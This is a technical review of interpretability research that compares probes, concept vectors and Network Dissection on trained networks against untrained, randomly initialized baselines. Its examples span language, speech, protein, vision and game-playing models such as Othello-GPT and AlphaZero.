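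To test this, they trained probes to predict a nearby word from a single word's activations. For example, with the sentence "I love NLP" and a shift of two words to the left, the probe must predict "I" from the activations for "NLP". The possible answers were about 1,000 words of medium frequency. The random LSTMs did better at this task than every trained LSTM, including the language models that beat them at tagging.

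This result rules out the simplest sceptical explanation of the trained networks' scores, that their probes succeed only by recovering neighbouring words. If that were so, those probes should have scored lower at tagging than the probes on random networks, which recover neighbouring words better. The result is weaker evidence of how the probes on random networks succeed, because it shows that they can recover neighbouring words but not that they use them for tagging. Memorisation does, however, explain why their scores are high with many labels and collapse with few.

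Changing the amount of labelled data can even reverse the sign of the training gap. With the full set of labels, the encoders trained to repeat their input all scored below the random LSTM, but with 1% of the labels they scored between 64.6% and 69.8%, compared with 62.0% for the random LSTM. Training had taught them something about words that a probe with enough labels could learn on its own. A training gap measured with one quantity of labels therefore may not hold for another. Later researchers combined results across label quantities into a measure called description length, and applied it to randomized copies of ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs.

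### How much of a sentence embedding is word vectors

In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) tried to build the best sentence encoder they could without training it. Their three designs all started from GloVe, a set of pretrained word vectors with 300 numbers per word. The first multiplied each vector by a random matrix and pooled the results over the sentence, the second ran the vectors through a random LSTM, and the third used an echo state network. All three produced embeddings of 4,096 numbers. Wieting and Kiela then trained simple classifiers on these embeddings for ten standard tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review or the similarity of two sentences.

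Wieting and Kiela compared the best random encoder on each task with two well-known trained encoders. InferSent, which learns from labelled inference examples, was better by 1.7 points on average. A skip-thought encoder, a type of model that took around a month to train, was worse by 0.4 points. They note that the skip-thought comparison is somewhat unfair because that encoder used older word vectors. Picking the best of three random encoders for each task also slightly favors the random side. But these effects would have to be large for the month of training to seem worthwhile.

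The word vectors mattered more than InferSent's training. When Wieting and Kiela replaced GloVe with random vectors and kept the encoders random, scores fell by an average of 5.4 points, about three times what that training had added. The loss was 9.3 points on one sentiment task and 0.9 on paraphrase detection. Sentiment depends on what words mean, which random vectors do not encode. Noticing that two sentences share a word often helps in judging whether they are similar, and this works with any vectors.

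Embedding size also affects accuracy. An average of GloVe vectors has 300 dimensions, so a classifier trained on it has far fewer weights than one trained on the output of a 4,096-dimensional encoder. On question-type classification, the average scored 81.5%, the random matrix 88.8%, and InferSent 90.8%. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommend using a random projection as wide as the trained encoder, or an untrained copy of the encoder, as the baseline.

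How the random weights are drawn matters less, with one exception. Five ways of drawing them for the random LSTM gave averages between 80.8 and 82.3 over the ten tasks. Drawing them from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, much wider than usual, gave 69.4. A researcher who used that distribution would have found a large gap between the trained and random encoders and wrongly attributed it to training.

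On Conneau and colleagues' probing tasks, the random encoders did about as well as the trained ones when individual words were enough to answer. The random matrix scored 97.1% on word content, higher than both trained encoders. The trained encoders did better when the answer depended on word order. The skip-thought encoder scored 82.1% on top-level phrases, compared with 76.2% for the best random encoder, and 68.9% on swapped clauses, compared with 63.1%.

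One of Wieting and Kiela's results casts doubt on a 2018 finding by Conneau and colleagues. In the word-replacement task, the probe classifies whether one word of a sentence has been replaced, as in "I didn't come here to reunite you", where the original had "undermine". Conneau and colleagues' untrained BiLSTM scored 73.3%. This puzzled them, because a random network has no information about which words fit together, and they concluded that the architecture must have some helpful bias. Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM scored 49.7%, which is about chance.

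Conneau and colleagues also got 73.0% with a simple linear classifier, so the type of probe is not the reason. A more likely cause is a flaw that Wieting and Kiela found in the software for some max-pooled encoders. The software processes sentences in batches and pads the shorter ones with zeros. If max pooling includes the zeros, any unit with only negative activations comes out as zero, so the embedding contains information about how the sentence was batched. In some datasets, that information was a strong clue to the label. The flaw altered 59% of the sentences in a set of product reviews, and 82% of the altered sentences were positive. A random LSTM scored 84.0% on these reviews with the flaw and 78.7% in Wieting and Kiela's main comparison.

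Wieting and Kiela do not connect the flaw with the word-replacement task, so the link is a guess, but Conneau and colleagues' figures support it. Seven of their eight max-pooled BiLSTMs, trained or untrained, scored between 73.2% and 73.6%, and none of the eight without max pooling scored above 55.6%. It is hard to explain such similar scores by anything the networks had learned. A surprisingly high score from an untrained network may indicate a leak in the experiment, which is worth checking for before crediting the architecture.

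### Syntax trees from a random layer

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked for more than a label per word. They tested whether a network's activations contain the whole parse tree of a sentence, in which lines connect each word to the words it depends on. Their probe is a matrix B that defines a distance between two words with activations hᵢ and hⱼ:

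d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖².

They trained B to bring this squared distance as close as possible to the number of links between the two words in the tree. For a new sentence, they computed the distance between every pair of words, connected the words using the set of links with the smallest total distance, and counted how many links were correct. They also measured how well the predicted distances correlated with the true ones.

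| Representation | Links correct | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo's word embeddings, without context | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| Every word linked to the next, no network | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| Average of nearby word embeddings, closer words counting more | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| Random BiLSTM on ELMo's word embeddings | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT (large version), layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

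The random BiLSTM was the best baseline but scored 17.2 points below ELMo, a much clearer gap than most of those in the sentence tasks. Hewitt and Manning found that its trees were mostly simple variations on a chain linking each word to the next. The probe is also deliberately limited to a linear transformation of the activations, so it has little capacity to learn parsing itself.

How well the random layer seems to do depends partly on the measure. It gets more than three quarters as many links right as ELMo does, and its distances correlate at 0.73 with the true ones. Hewitt and Manning say that the matrix they were looking for exists for ELMo and BERT but not for the baselines. Judging by these scores, the difference seems to be one of degree, though a large one.

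The random BiLSTM is a better baseline for ELMo than for BERT. It has the same width as ELMo's trained layer and uses the same trained word embeddings, so ELMo's 17.2-point lead over it measures the gain from training the recurrent layer. BERT is a transformer with different embeddings, so its 22.7-point lead reflects both training and architecture. Separating the two effects would require an untrained BERT.

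### Phonemes in speech networks

Several studies had found that speech networks encode phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, such as the "b" in "bat". In *Analyzing analytical methods*, Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020) noted that none of the phoneme-probing studies they reviewed had reported a score for an untrained copy of the network. They compared trained and untrained versions of three models: a transformer trained to transcribe audiobooks, a recurrent network trained to match spoken captions with photographs, and a second recurrent network, built to be as similar as possible to the first, trained to transcribe the same captions.

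They probed each model at two scales. The local probe, a linear classifier, predicted the phoneme being spoken at a single moment from the activations at that moment. The global probe predicted which phonemes occurred anywhere in an utterance from activations pooled over the whole utterance. Each probe's score was the share of errors it removed compared with always predicting the most common answer.

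Training made a large difference for the transformer with both the local and the global probe. For the recurrent network trained on photographs, the local probe did almost as well at every layer on the untrained copy as on the trained one. The recurrent network trained on transcription showed a similar pattern. Chrupała and colleagues write that they would have concluded from the local probe alone that training has little effect on how recurrent networks encode phonemes. With the global probe, however, the trained and untrained scores separated from the first recurrent layer onwards.

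They explain the contrast between architectures by how each one combines information over time. An untrained recurrent layer mixes the current sound with the moments just before it, and a little context makes a phoneme easier to recognise, so the local probe's score on the untrained recurrent networks rose with depth. An untrained transformer mixes the whole utterance together from its first layer, which makes the current sound hard to pick out, so its local score stayed flat.

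Chrupała and colleagues also repeated the comparison using representational similarity analysis, which needs no labels for training. It checks whether inputs with similar phonemes also have similar activations. For whole utterances, they measured similarity by the number of phonemes that must be inserted, deleted or changed to turn one utterance into another. This method separated trained from untrained models about as well as the global probe did. At single moments, it gave low values for both and was not very informative. For the network trained on photographs, they also checked whether the match arose merely because captions of similar pictures contain similar words. Most of the match was still attributable to the sounds.

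They recommend using global methods alongside local ones, partly because global scores respond more to training. But they also report that averaging an untrained recurrent network's activations over an utterance brings the activations close to zero, which leaves the probe little information. Some of the larger gap between trained and untrained scores may therefore come from the averaging, which particularly hurts the untrained network, rather than from a better measure of what the trained network has learned. This makes their reason for recommending global methods less convincing, but their advice to report untrained scores for every method still holds.

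### Biological sequences and newer speech models

Most of the text and speech networks above are small by present standards. Many recent papers that include untrained networks deal with molecules and proteins, which researchers write as strings of letters and feed to the same kinds of models as text. Pretraining generally has a clear benefit in this work. *Probing Chemical Language Models* (2026) tested eight pretrained models, and randomly initialized versions of six of them, on recognising 78 molecular substructures. Most of the pretrained models did substantially better than their untrained versions. The most recent model was a partial exception, with much weaker scores in its lower layers.

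For proteins, the size of the benefit depends on the task. *recAMPLIFY* (2026), which introduces a family of protein models, cites 2026 work by Le Breton and colleagues as finding the largest benefit, up to 57.7% over a random baseline, in predicting the stability of small designed proteins. Among properties of single positions in the sequence, the benefit was clearest for secondary structure, the local folding of the chain into helices and strands.

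Architecture also affects the untrained baseline. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) compared pretrained and randomly initialized protein models on secondary structure. Without pretraining, the older ProtBERT fell almost to chance, while newer designs kept substantially more of their performance. The paper suggests that how the newer models encode position may be responsible, but they also differ from ProtBERT in other ways. Switching from ProtBERT to one of these newer designs would raise the untrained baseline, and possibly narrow the gap between trained and untrained models, even if pretraining taught both models the same things.

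A transformer with random weights can score well on protein tasks because related proteins have similar sequences and often similar functions. *Diffusion Sequence Models for Enhanced Protein Representation and Generation* (2025) controls for this with a copy of the protein model ESM2 whose weights are randomized. The copy still places similar sequences close together, so a linear probe on it measures how well sequence similarity alone predicts the labels. The paper adds a lower control that replaces the embeddings with random vectors, which don't preserve sequence similarity.

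The gap between trained and untrained networks can still be small on text, however. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* could not distinguish sentiment probes on trained BERT from probes on re-randomized copies. Like the earlier contrast between the molecule generator and the Python model, this result shows that a gap measured for one concept or model cannot safely be assumed to hold for another.

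Recent evidence on speech is more limited. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) follows HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, two widely used speech models, through pretraining from scratch and trains probes for phonemes and pitch along the way. This design can show when a property becomes easier to decode, and a probe fitted before the first update would supply the untrained baseline. The paper also trains a linear phoneme probe as a check on its main one, which has a hidden layer. Using a simpler probe limits what the probe itself can learn, but it cannot replace the untrained baseline. Chrupała and colleagues' local probe was linear, and it still identified phonemes in their recurrent network almost as well before the network was trained with photographs as after.

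## Concept vectors and unit labels in untrained vision networks

Researchers use concept activation vectors to represent a concept such as "striped" as a direction in an image network's activation space and measure how the network's predictions change along that direction. They use Network Dissection to label individual units with names such as "grass" or "car". Each method has its own statistical control, but neither control uses an untrained network, so a good result may still depend little on training.

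### From example images to a concept score

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced concept activation vectors and a procedure for using them called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). An analyst could use TCAV to test, for example, whether stripes matter to a network's score for "zebra".

1. She collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs.
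2. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations f(x) at one layer.
3. She trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.
4. For each zebra photograph, she computes how fast the zebra score would rise if the activations moved a tiny step along v. If h is the part of the network that turns f(x) into the zebra score, this sensitivity is S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.
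5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

If the zebra score would rise for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. Only the sign of S(x) counts, so a tiny rise contributes as much as a large one.

The classifier in step 3 is an ordinary linear probe, and its held-out accuracy measures whether the concept is decodable. The TCAV score is meant to measure whether the network uses the concept, a distinction that *α-TCAV* (2026) also draws. Kim and colleagues tested whether the score does this, using photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image. They trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions, and then removed the captions to see how much each network had relied on them. The networks still recognised cabs well, and the TCAV score for the cab images was also high. This is good evidence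 that TCAV can measure whether a trained network uses a concept, at least when the competing concepts are as distinct as a picture and a caption.

### What the random-concept test holds fixed

Any two sets of images yield a vector, including two random sets. Kim and colleagues guard against meaningless vectors by repeating the procedure with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and using a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test.

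*Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version that also fits vectors to pairs of random image sets. It compares the TCAV scores of these vectors with those of the real concept and accepts the concept if the p-value is below 0.01. The scores from random pairs often average very close to 0.5.

In both versions, the null model uses meaningless concept examples and a fully trained network. The test can therefore show whether stripes affect the zebra score more consistently than an arbitrary collection of photographs does, but not whether the effect required training.

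An untrained network can pass the t-test. At the layer just before the class scores, the zebra score is a weighted sum of the activations, w · f(x) + b. The gradient is w for every photograph, so S(x) is always w · v. The TCAV score is therefore 1 if w · v is positive and 0 if it is negative, with or without training. All 500 vectors are computed using the same striped photographs. If the untrained layer separates these from random photographs reasonably well, the vectors point in similar directions and w · v usually keeps the same sign. The t-test then finds a significant difference from 0.5.

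With random weights, however, the sign is random, so a second untrained network is as likely to score 0 as 1. A score of 1 at this layer is therefore weak evidence by itself. Many sensible results are harder to get by luck, and Kim and colleagues found several, such as red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. An analyst could check how much luck contributes by running TCAV on several untrained copies and seeing how much the scores vary. Kim and colleagues mention that randomized networks produce saliency maps (pictures of which pixels matter to a prediction) similar to those of trained networks, but they ran their own tests on trained networks.

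Counting only the signs of S(x) is also unreliable in trained networks when a concept has almost no influence on a class, because S(x) stays near zero and small fluctuations flip its sign. According to *α-TCAV*, more example images can make the vector stable while the signs remain unstable, and the paper replaces the signs with smooth scores. The vector also depends on which random images the analyst draws. This is still true of a simpler variant described in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), which skips the classifier and subtracts the average activations of the random images from those of the concept images.

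### Reading colour and shape from random weights

Kim and colleagues also used the accuracy of the classifiers in step 3 to estimate where a network learns each concept. Accuracy for simple concepts such as colours was high at every layer, while accuracy for objects and people rose in the later layers. They describe this estimate as a rough lower bound on the layer at which the network learns a concept. This claim, like any layer-by-layer claim about learning, needs the same accuracy measurements from an untrained copy of the network.

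Direct measurements of concept-vector accuracy on untrained networks seem to be scarce. The closest are in *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020), which trained linear classifiers on the upper layers of untrained AlexNet and ResNet-50 image networks. These are the same kind of probe used to find concept vectors, except that they choose among several classes instead of separating one concept from random images.

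One of their datasets combines shapes, textures and colours independently, with seven classes of each in the test, so chance is 14.3%. Probes decoded colour perfectly from untrained ResNet-50 and from the last convolutional layer of untrained AlexNet. Accuracy was lower for shape and lowest for texture, but well above chance for both. Each image in the second dataset shows a large letter built from small copies of another letter. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture, and with 23 classes, chance is 4.3%. The probes identified each letter with more than 60% accuracy from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, but with only about 25% from ResNet-50.

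Hermann and Lampinen then trained each network to classify one property and probed it for all of them. The trained property became easier to decode, unless it was already at the ceiling. The other properties became harder to decode than before training, though they stayed above chance. Training therefore produces negative gaps in vision too, as it did for word content in Conneau and colleagues' sentence encoders.

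After training on images where shape and colour both perfectly predicted the correct answer, AlexNet represented colour almost perfectly, while shape was less decodable in some layers than in the untrained network. When shape and texture both predicted the answer, the network favoured shape. This order of preference (colour, shape, texture) matches the order of decodability in the untrained networks. A network may therefore rely heavily on colour even when the training gap for colour is small, because training tends to build on features that are already easy to decode. The evidence comes from artificial images, and Hermann and Lampinen used the same initial weights across experiments, so other initializations might give somewhat different figures.

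They also found that trained networks' representations resembled those of an untrained network more than those of networks trained on a different task. Earlier work on natural images, which they review, is consistent with this. Features from untrained networks transferred well to classification, and networks classified surprisingly well when researchers trained only the normalization layers' parameters and left the other weights random.

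### High accuracy for the wrong concept

Many researchers also take a probe's accuracy as a sign that the vector matches its concept. *LG-CAV* (2024), for instance, uses test accuracy to estimate whether a vector faithfully represents a concept.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) show that this is unsafe. They built probes to rely on spurious correlations instead of the concept, and these were nearly as accurate as standard probes. If most of the striped photographs show animals on grass, for example, a probe can separate them from random photographs by detecting green. They argue that standard probes are more likely to pick up such correlations than to capture the intended concept alone. They recommend checking whether the evidence for a concept comes from the part of the image that contains it, and whether the result holds when the image is altered. Probes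 that ignored the concept's position in the image, or that took account of where it appeared, matched their concepts better.

An untrained baseline solves only part of this problem. Random weights preserve colour well, so a probe that relies on green grass would probably score well on both networks, and the training gap would be small. But if the probe relies on an animal in the photograph, and only the trained network makes animals easy to recognise, the training gap for "striped" would be large and real. It would be evidence that the network learned about animals rather than stripes, so a researcher needs to check separately whether the vector matches the concept.

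Researchers also commonly check concept vectors by inspecting images. Kim and colleagues sorted photographs by how closely their activations matched a vector, and the striped images closest to the "CEO" vector showed pinstripes. They also generated images that maximally activate a vector. Such images can reveal a badly mismatched concept, but they need to be compared with results from an untrained network. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) generated textures using VGG, an image network, with random weights. It notes that if a visualization works equally well on an untrained network, it explains the architecture rather than the effects of training.

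### How Network Dissection names a unit

A concept vector can combine every activation in a layer, whereas *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) examined whether single units correspond to concepts. It compared each convolutional unit's activation map with the labels in the Broden dataset. People had labelled 1,197 objects, parts, scenes, materials and textures, and software added colours. Most labels cover particular pixels, but scene and texture labels cover whole images.

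For each unit, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run every image through the network and find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image, interpolating between the values, and mark the pixels at or above that level.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the pixels that are either marked or labelled. This ratio, taken over the whole dataset, is the intersection over union (IoU).
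4. Give the unit the name of its highest-scoring concept, and call it a detector if the IoU is above 0.04.

Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by its number of unique detectors, the number of different concepts with at least one detector. They report that changing the cut-off changes the counts but leaves the ranking of networks stable.

The difficulty of reaching an IoU of 0.04 depends on the size of the concept. The table shows how much of a unit's active area must fall on the concept to reach that IoU, assuming the unit is active on 0.5% of the image area.

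| Share of image area covered by the concept | Share of the unit's active area that must fall on it to reach 0.04 | Share expected from random placement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 19% | 2% |
| 10% | 81% | 10% |

An untrained network is a better null model than activity scattered at random over the images, which would never pass and is therefore too easy to beat. A random filter's activity follows some visual pattern, and step 4 picks the best match for it among 1,197 concepts.

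For a small concept, a unit can also pass when more than 90% of its active area lies outside the concept. This helps explain a later criticism by Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020). They found that units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had classed as object detectors missed many examples of their objects and often responded to other things, which makes them poor detectors in the everyday sense.

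Bau and colleagues showed human raters the image patches that most strongly activated each unit of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. Among units that people could interpret, the raters accepted 71% of the method's names in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of names written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the method's names. The raters' more favorable judgments are compatible with the misses and false alarms that Gale and colleagues counted, because raters who see only the strongest responses cannot notice those errors.

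### Detectors before and during training

Bau and colleagues included an untrained AlexNet among their networks, but they do not state its detector count in the text. They found that object and part detectors began to appear in AlexNet's last convolutional layer after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, slightly more than one pass through the 2.4 million training photographs.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the work, followed individual units during training. One already detected snowy mountains at step 2,446. Two others detected roads at first, but one later switched to cars and the other to airplanes. The number of named units can therefore stay the same while the names change. The counts for the last convolutional layer, from MIT CSAIL's results pages for steps 12,164, 1,200,818 and 2,400,818,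 confirm this.

| Training step | Detectors among 256 units | Different concepts detected |
|---|---|---|
| 12,164 | 88 | 29 |
| 1,200,818 | 102 | 64 |
| 2,400,818 | 99 | 61 |

The number of detectors rose by only 16% between the first two rows, but the number of concepts more than doubled. At step 12,164, ten units were labeled "grass" and nine "sky". A researcher who counted only detectors would have missed most of what the network learned after that point.

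Even earlier, at step 1,108, the network had completed about 12% of its first pass through the training photographs. MIT CSAIL's page for that step lists 166 of the 384 units in the second-to-last convolutional layer as detectors. They cover 20 concepts, and at least 19 of the units are labeled "grass", with an IoU of up to 0.14. Broden classes grass as an object, but a filter for green or for fine texture could find much of it. An early unit may therefore be labeled an object detector when it responds mainly to color or texture. These counts make it seem unlikely that there are no detectors at step zero, though they don't establish how many there are.

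Object detectors in the ordinary sense appear to need more training on more varied images. *A critical analysis of self-supervision* (2019) trained networks on a single image and found no units specialised for objects such as dog faces, even in the higher layers. Bau and colleagues found that networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving image puzzles, developed many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors.

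They found almost no colour detectors in a network trained to colour black-and-white photographs, and they suggest that units come to represent what the training task requires. The lack of colour in the network's input could explain the result more simply, since an untrained copy given the same input would presumably have almost no colour detectors either.

### Rotating the units

Bau and colleagues tested whether single units have special status or whether any direction in a trained layer would match some concept. They multiplied the 256 activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer by a random rotation matrix, so each new "unit" was a random mixture of the old ones. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on scenes and on objects, and the number fell for both.

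Rotating the activations preserves all the information in them. A linear probe with weights w gives the same answer on the rotated activations if its weights rotate too, since (Qw) · (Qf(x)) = w · f(x). The accuracy of a concept activation vector can therefore stay the same while the dissection count falls by 80%. Zhou and colleagues also confirmed that the rest of the network could work with rotated activations. They reset and retrained the layers above the rotation, and the network reached 51.7% accuracy on scenes, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without rotating.

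A fully rotated AlexNet still has 49 detectors, covering 17 concepts, among the 384 units of its second-to-last convolutional layer, according to MIT CSAIL's results page. At least 11 are labeled "grid", a texture, and one of these has an IoU of 0.17, well above that of any object detector listed. Simple repeating patterns apparently remain detectable along arbitrary directions in activation space.

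The rotated network is a null model for the claim that individual units line up with concepts. It is itself a trained network, so it cannot directly measure what training contributed, but it provides indirect evidence because random weights have no preferred directions. If the entries of a weight matrix W are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution centred on zero, then QW has the same distribution as W for any fixed rotation Q. Rotating an untrained layer before the nonlinear step therefore produces another equally typical untrained layer, with the same expected number of detectors.

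ReLU complicates this argument because it acts on each unit separately, so the units of an untrained layer could differ from random mixtures of them even without learning. Rotating an untrained AlexNet's activations after ReLU would show how much of the 80% drop comes from this effect. Until someone does this, the drop is good evidence that single units matter in the trained network, but somewhat weaker evidence that training made them matter.

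Detector counts also vary for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Bau and colleagues found that adding batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, sharply reduced the number of detectors, although accuracy was 50.5% with it and 50.0% without. But training from different random starting weights gave similar counts.

### Face and number units without training

Neuroscientists sometimes study untrained networks for their own sake instead of using them as controls. Monkeys have brain cells that respond selectively to faces, and researchers disagree about whether these cells require visual experience. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) found face-selective units in randomly initialized networks. These units shared many characteristics with the monkey cells, and the networks could use them to detect faces.

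In an earlier conference abstract, *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) recorded the responses of AlexNet's last convolutional layer to faces and 15 other classes of image. They had randomly permuted the network's weights, which keeps the values but destroys their arrangement. A companion abstract from the same group reported units selective for the number of items in an image, also in AlexNet with permuted weights. A follow-up, *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, instead drew the weights from a Gaussian distribution, scaled to keep signal strength balanced across layers.

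Selectivity is a much weaker property than detection. A unit is selective for faces if it responds reliably more strongly to them than to other images. Suppose a unit's responses to faces average one standard deviation higher than its responses to everything else. With 200 faces and 3,000 other images, the difference would be significant under any standard test. But a detector that used this unit alone, with a threshold halfway between the two averages, would flag about 138 of the faces and 926 of the other images, so only 13% of the flagged images would be faces. A classifier that combines many such units could do far better, so the single unit's poor performance is compatible with Baek and colleagues' finding that the untrained network can detect faces.

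Telling faces from other objects is also easier than telling faces from one another. *Challenging the Classical View* trained readouts on an untrained network using two of three camera angles on each face, and tested them on the third. Across the layers tested, accuracy was 15.5% to 16.5% for facial expression, which is close to chance, and 6.1% to 13.6% for identity. These results suggest that random weights supply little of what a network needs to recognise an expression from a new angle, so a high score on that task would be much better evidence of training than finding a unit that prefers faces. They do not refute the existence of face-selective units, since the two studies set different tasks.

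## Probing for world and game states against raw inputs and random weights

Some of the boldest claims based on probes are that networks contain "world models", internal records of the situation their input describes. Typically, a probe reads the layout of a game board or the location of a city from a network trained only on lists of moves or ordinary text. How much of the probe's score to credit to training depends on the amount of computation needed to get the concept from the input. A chess program that receives the whole board already has every piece's position, while a network that receives only the moves has to compute the positions, although some facts about the board take almost no computation even then.

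### Othello from a list of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its input was each game's list of tile names, with no information about the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because a version trained without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

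Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each tile was black, white or empty. A probe that always predicts "empty" is right 53% of the time. The table gives accuracy at each network's best layer.

| Probe | Untrained | Trained on championship games | Trained on random legal games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 73.3% | 76.4% | 79.6% |
| One hidden layer | 74.6% | 90.6% | 98.3% |

The untrained network scores well above 53% because empty tiles are easy to identify. Players never remove discs from the board, so apart from the four tiles that start filled, a tile is occupied exactly when its name appears in the list of moves. Li and colleagues point out that occupancy is a linear function of the input. Attention in an untrained transformer takes a roughly even average over the moves so far, and a linear probe can detect whether a tile's random embedding is part of that average.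 A probe that identified every empty tile and guessed the colour of the others at random would score 53% plus half of 47%, or 76.5%, slightly more than the untrained network did.

Colour is much harder to determine because each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and later moves can flip them back. The more flexible probe widened the gap between the trained and untrained networks from 6 points to 24, adding nearly 19 points on the trained network and only 1.3 on the untrained one. The probe's one hidden layer was evidently not enough to compute the colours by itself.

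The linear probe's poor result depended on the labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. With these labels, a linear probe on the same trained network reached 99.6%. A disc is black if it is mine on black's turn or yours on white's turn. This is the XOR pattern again, and no linear probe can compute it from the two signals "mine" and "black's turn". The linear probe for black and white therefore showed a training effect of six points, although the trained network held a nearly complete record of the board.

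The untrained baseline Nanda and colleagues report is doubtful. It scores between 34% and 37%, far below the 61.8% they got by predicting each tile's most common state at each move, and below the 71% to 73% that Li and colleagues measured. A probe guessing evenly among three labels would score one third, so the baseline probe probably failed to learn anything. Empty tiles are just as easy to find under the new labels, so a working baseline should again score in the seventies. The gap between trained and untrained networks would then be about 25 points, still large but much less than the 65 their figures imply.

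Both teams also found evidence for a board representation by editing the activations to change what the probe read, which changed the network's predicted moves to suit the edited board. When Nanda and colleagues flipped a disc's colour this way, the average number of wrong predictions per board fell from 2.72 to 0.10. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the work to seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven learn the board's layout and develop very similar features. Some of that similarity could come from the input, though, because all the models read the same kind of move lists.

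### Chess with and without the board as input

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained similar transformers on 16 million human chess games, character by character in standard notation. He fitted a separate linear probe for each of the 64 squares to predict one of 13 classes: blank, or one of six piece types for either player. The best probe on the 16-layer network was 99.6% accurate, compared with 74.7% on an untrained copy, so training removed 98% of the probe errors.

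Karvonen argues that the board is not a linear function of the moves, so an accurate linear probe shows that the network has reconstructed it. This argument is convincing for the last 25 percentage points of the probe's accuracy but not for the first 75, because at least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty and each square has its own probe, which can learn what usually stands there.

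His results for each type of piece support this reading. He scores the probe with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the probe finds most of the squares with a given label and is usually right when it gives that label. The table covers the 16-layer network and the pieces of the player to move.

| Contents of the square | Untrained | Trained | Training gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.818 | 0.997 | 0.179 |
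| Rook | 0.646 | 0.995 | 0.349 |
| King | 0.644 | 0.997 | 0.353 |
| Pawn | 0.631 | 0.994 | 0.363 |
| Queen | 0.570 | 0.998 | 0.428 |
| Knight | 0.499 | 0.997 | 0.498 |
| Bishop | 0.475 | 0.998 | 0.523 |

The trained scores are nearly identical, so almost all the variation in the gap comes from the untrained network's scores. The untrained network does best on blank squares, then on kings, rooks and pawns, which tend to stay near their starting squares, and worst on knights and bishops, which players usually move early. A baseline that predicted each square's most common occupant at each move number, like the one for Othello, would show how much of the untrained score comes from these habits and how much from the random layers.

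Karvonen also probed for player skill, which is not part of the board state. He used Elo ratings, which rise when players win. His first probe predicted the white player's rating with an average error of 150 points on the trained network and 215 on the untrained one. Most players in the data had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor probe could not be far wrong. He therefore switched to separating players below 1550 from those above 2050. Accuracy was 90.5% for the trained network and 69.3% for the untrained one.

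The untrained network's skill score rose with depth, which Karvonen calls peculiar. In the untrained Othello network, however, the linear probe's accuracy on the board fell slightly with depth. Perhaps each random layer mixes in more combinations of characters, which helps a probe detect a diffuse property like playing style but makes individual moves harder to recover. Nobody seems to have tested this.

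AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, receives the board directly as a stack of 8-by-8 grids, one for each type of piece. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed its network for concepts taken from the evaluation function of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and for 116 concepts of their own. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to the input, which covers both easy and hard cases.

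A linear probe on the raw input can compute the difference in the number of pawns exactly, because it equals the sum of one grid minus the sum of another. Another of their examples, whether a player has a bishop on each colour of square, is nearly as easy. A player with two bishops almost always has one on each colour, so a probe only has to count them. The mobility of a player's pieces is much harder to compute, because it depends on which other pieces stand in their way.

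As controls, McGrath and colleagues trained one probe on the raw input and another to predict random numbers instead of a concept. They found that many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the input. This comparison alone cannot separate the effect of training from that of architecture, because each layer has 16,384 activations and the input has only 7,616 numbers. As they note, even an untrained network gives the probe many more numbers to work with.

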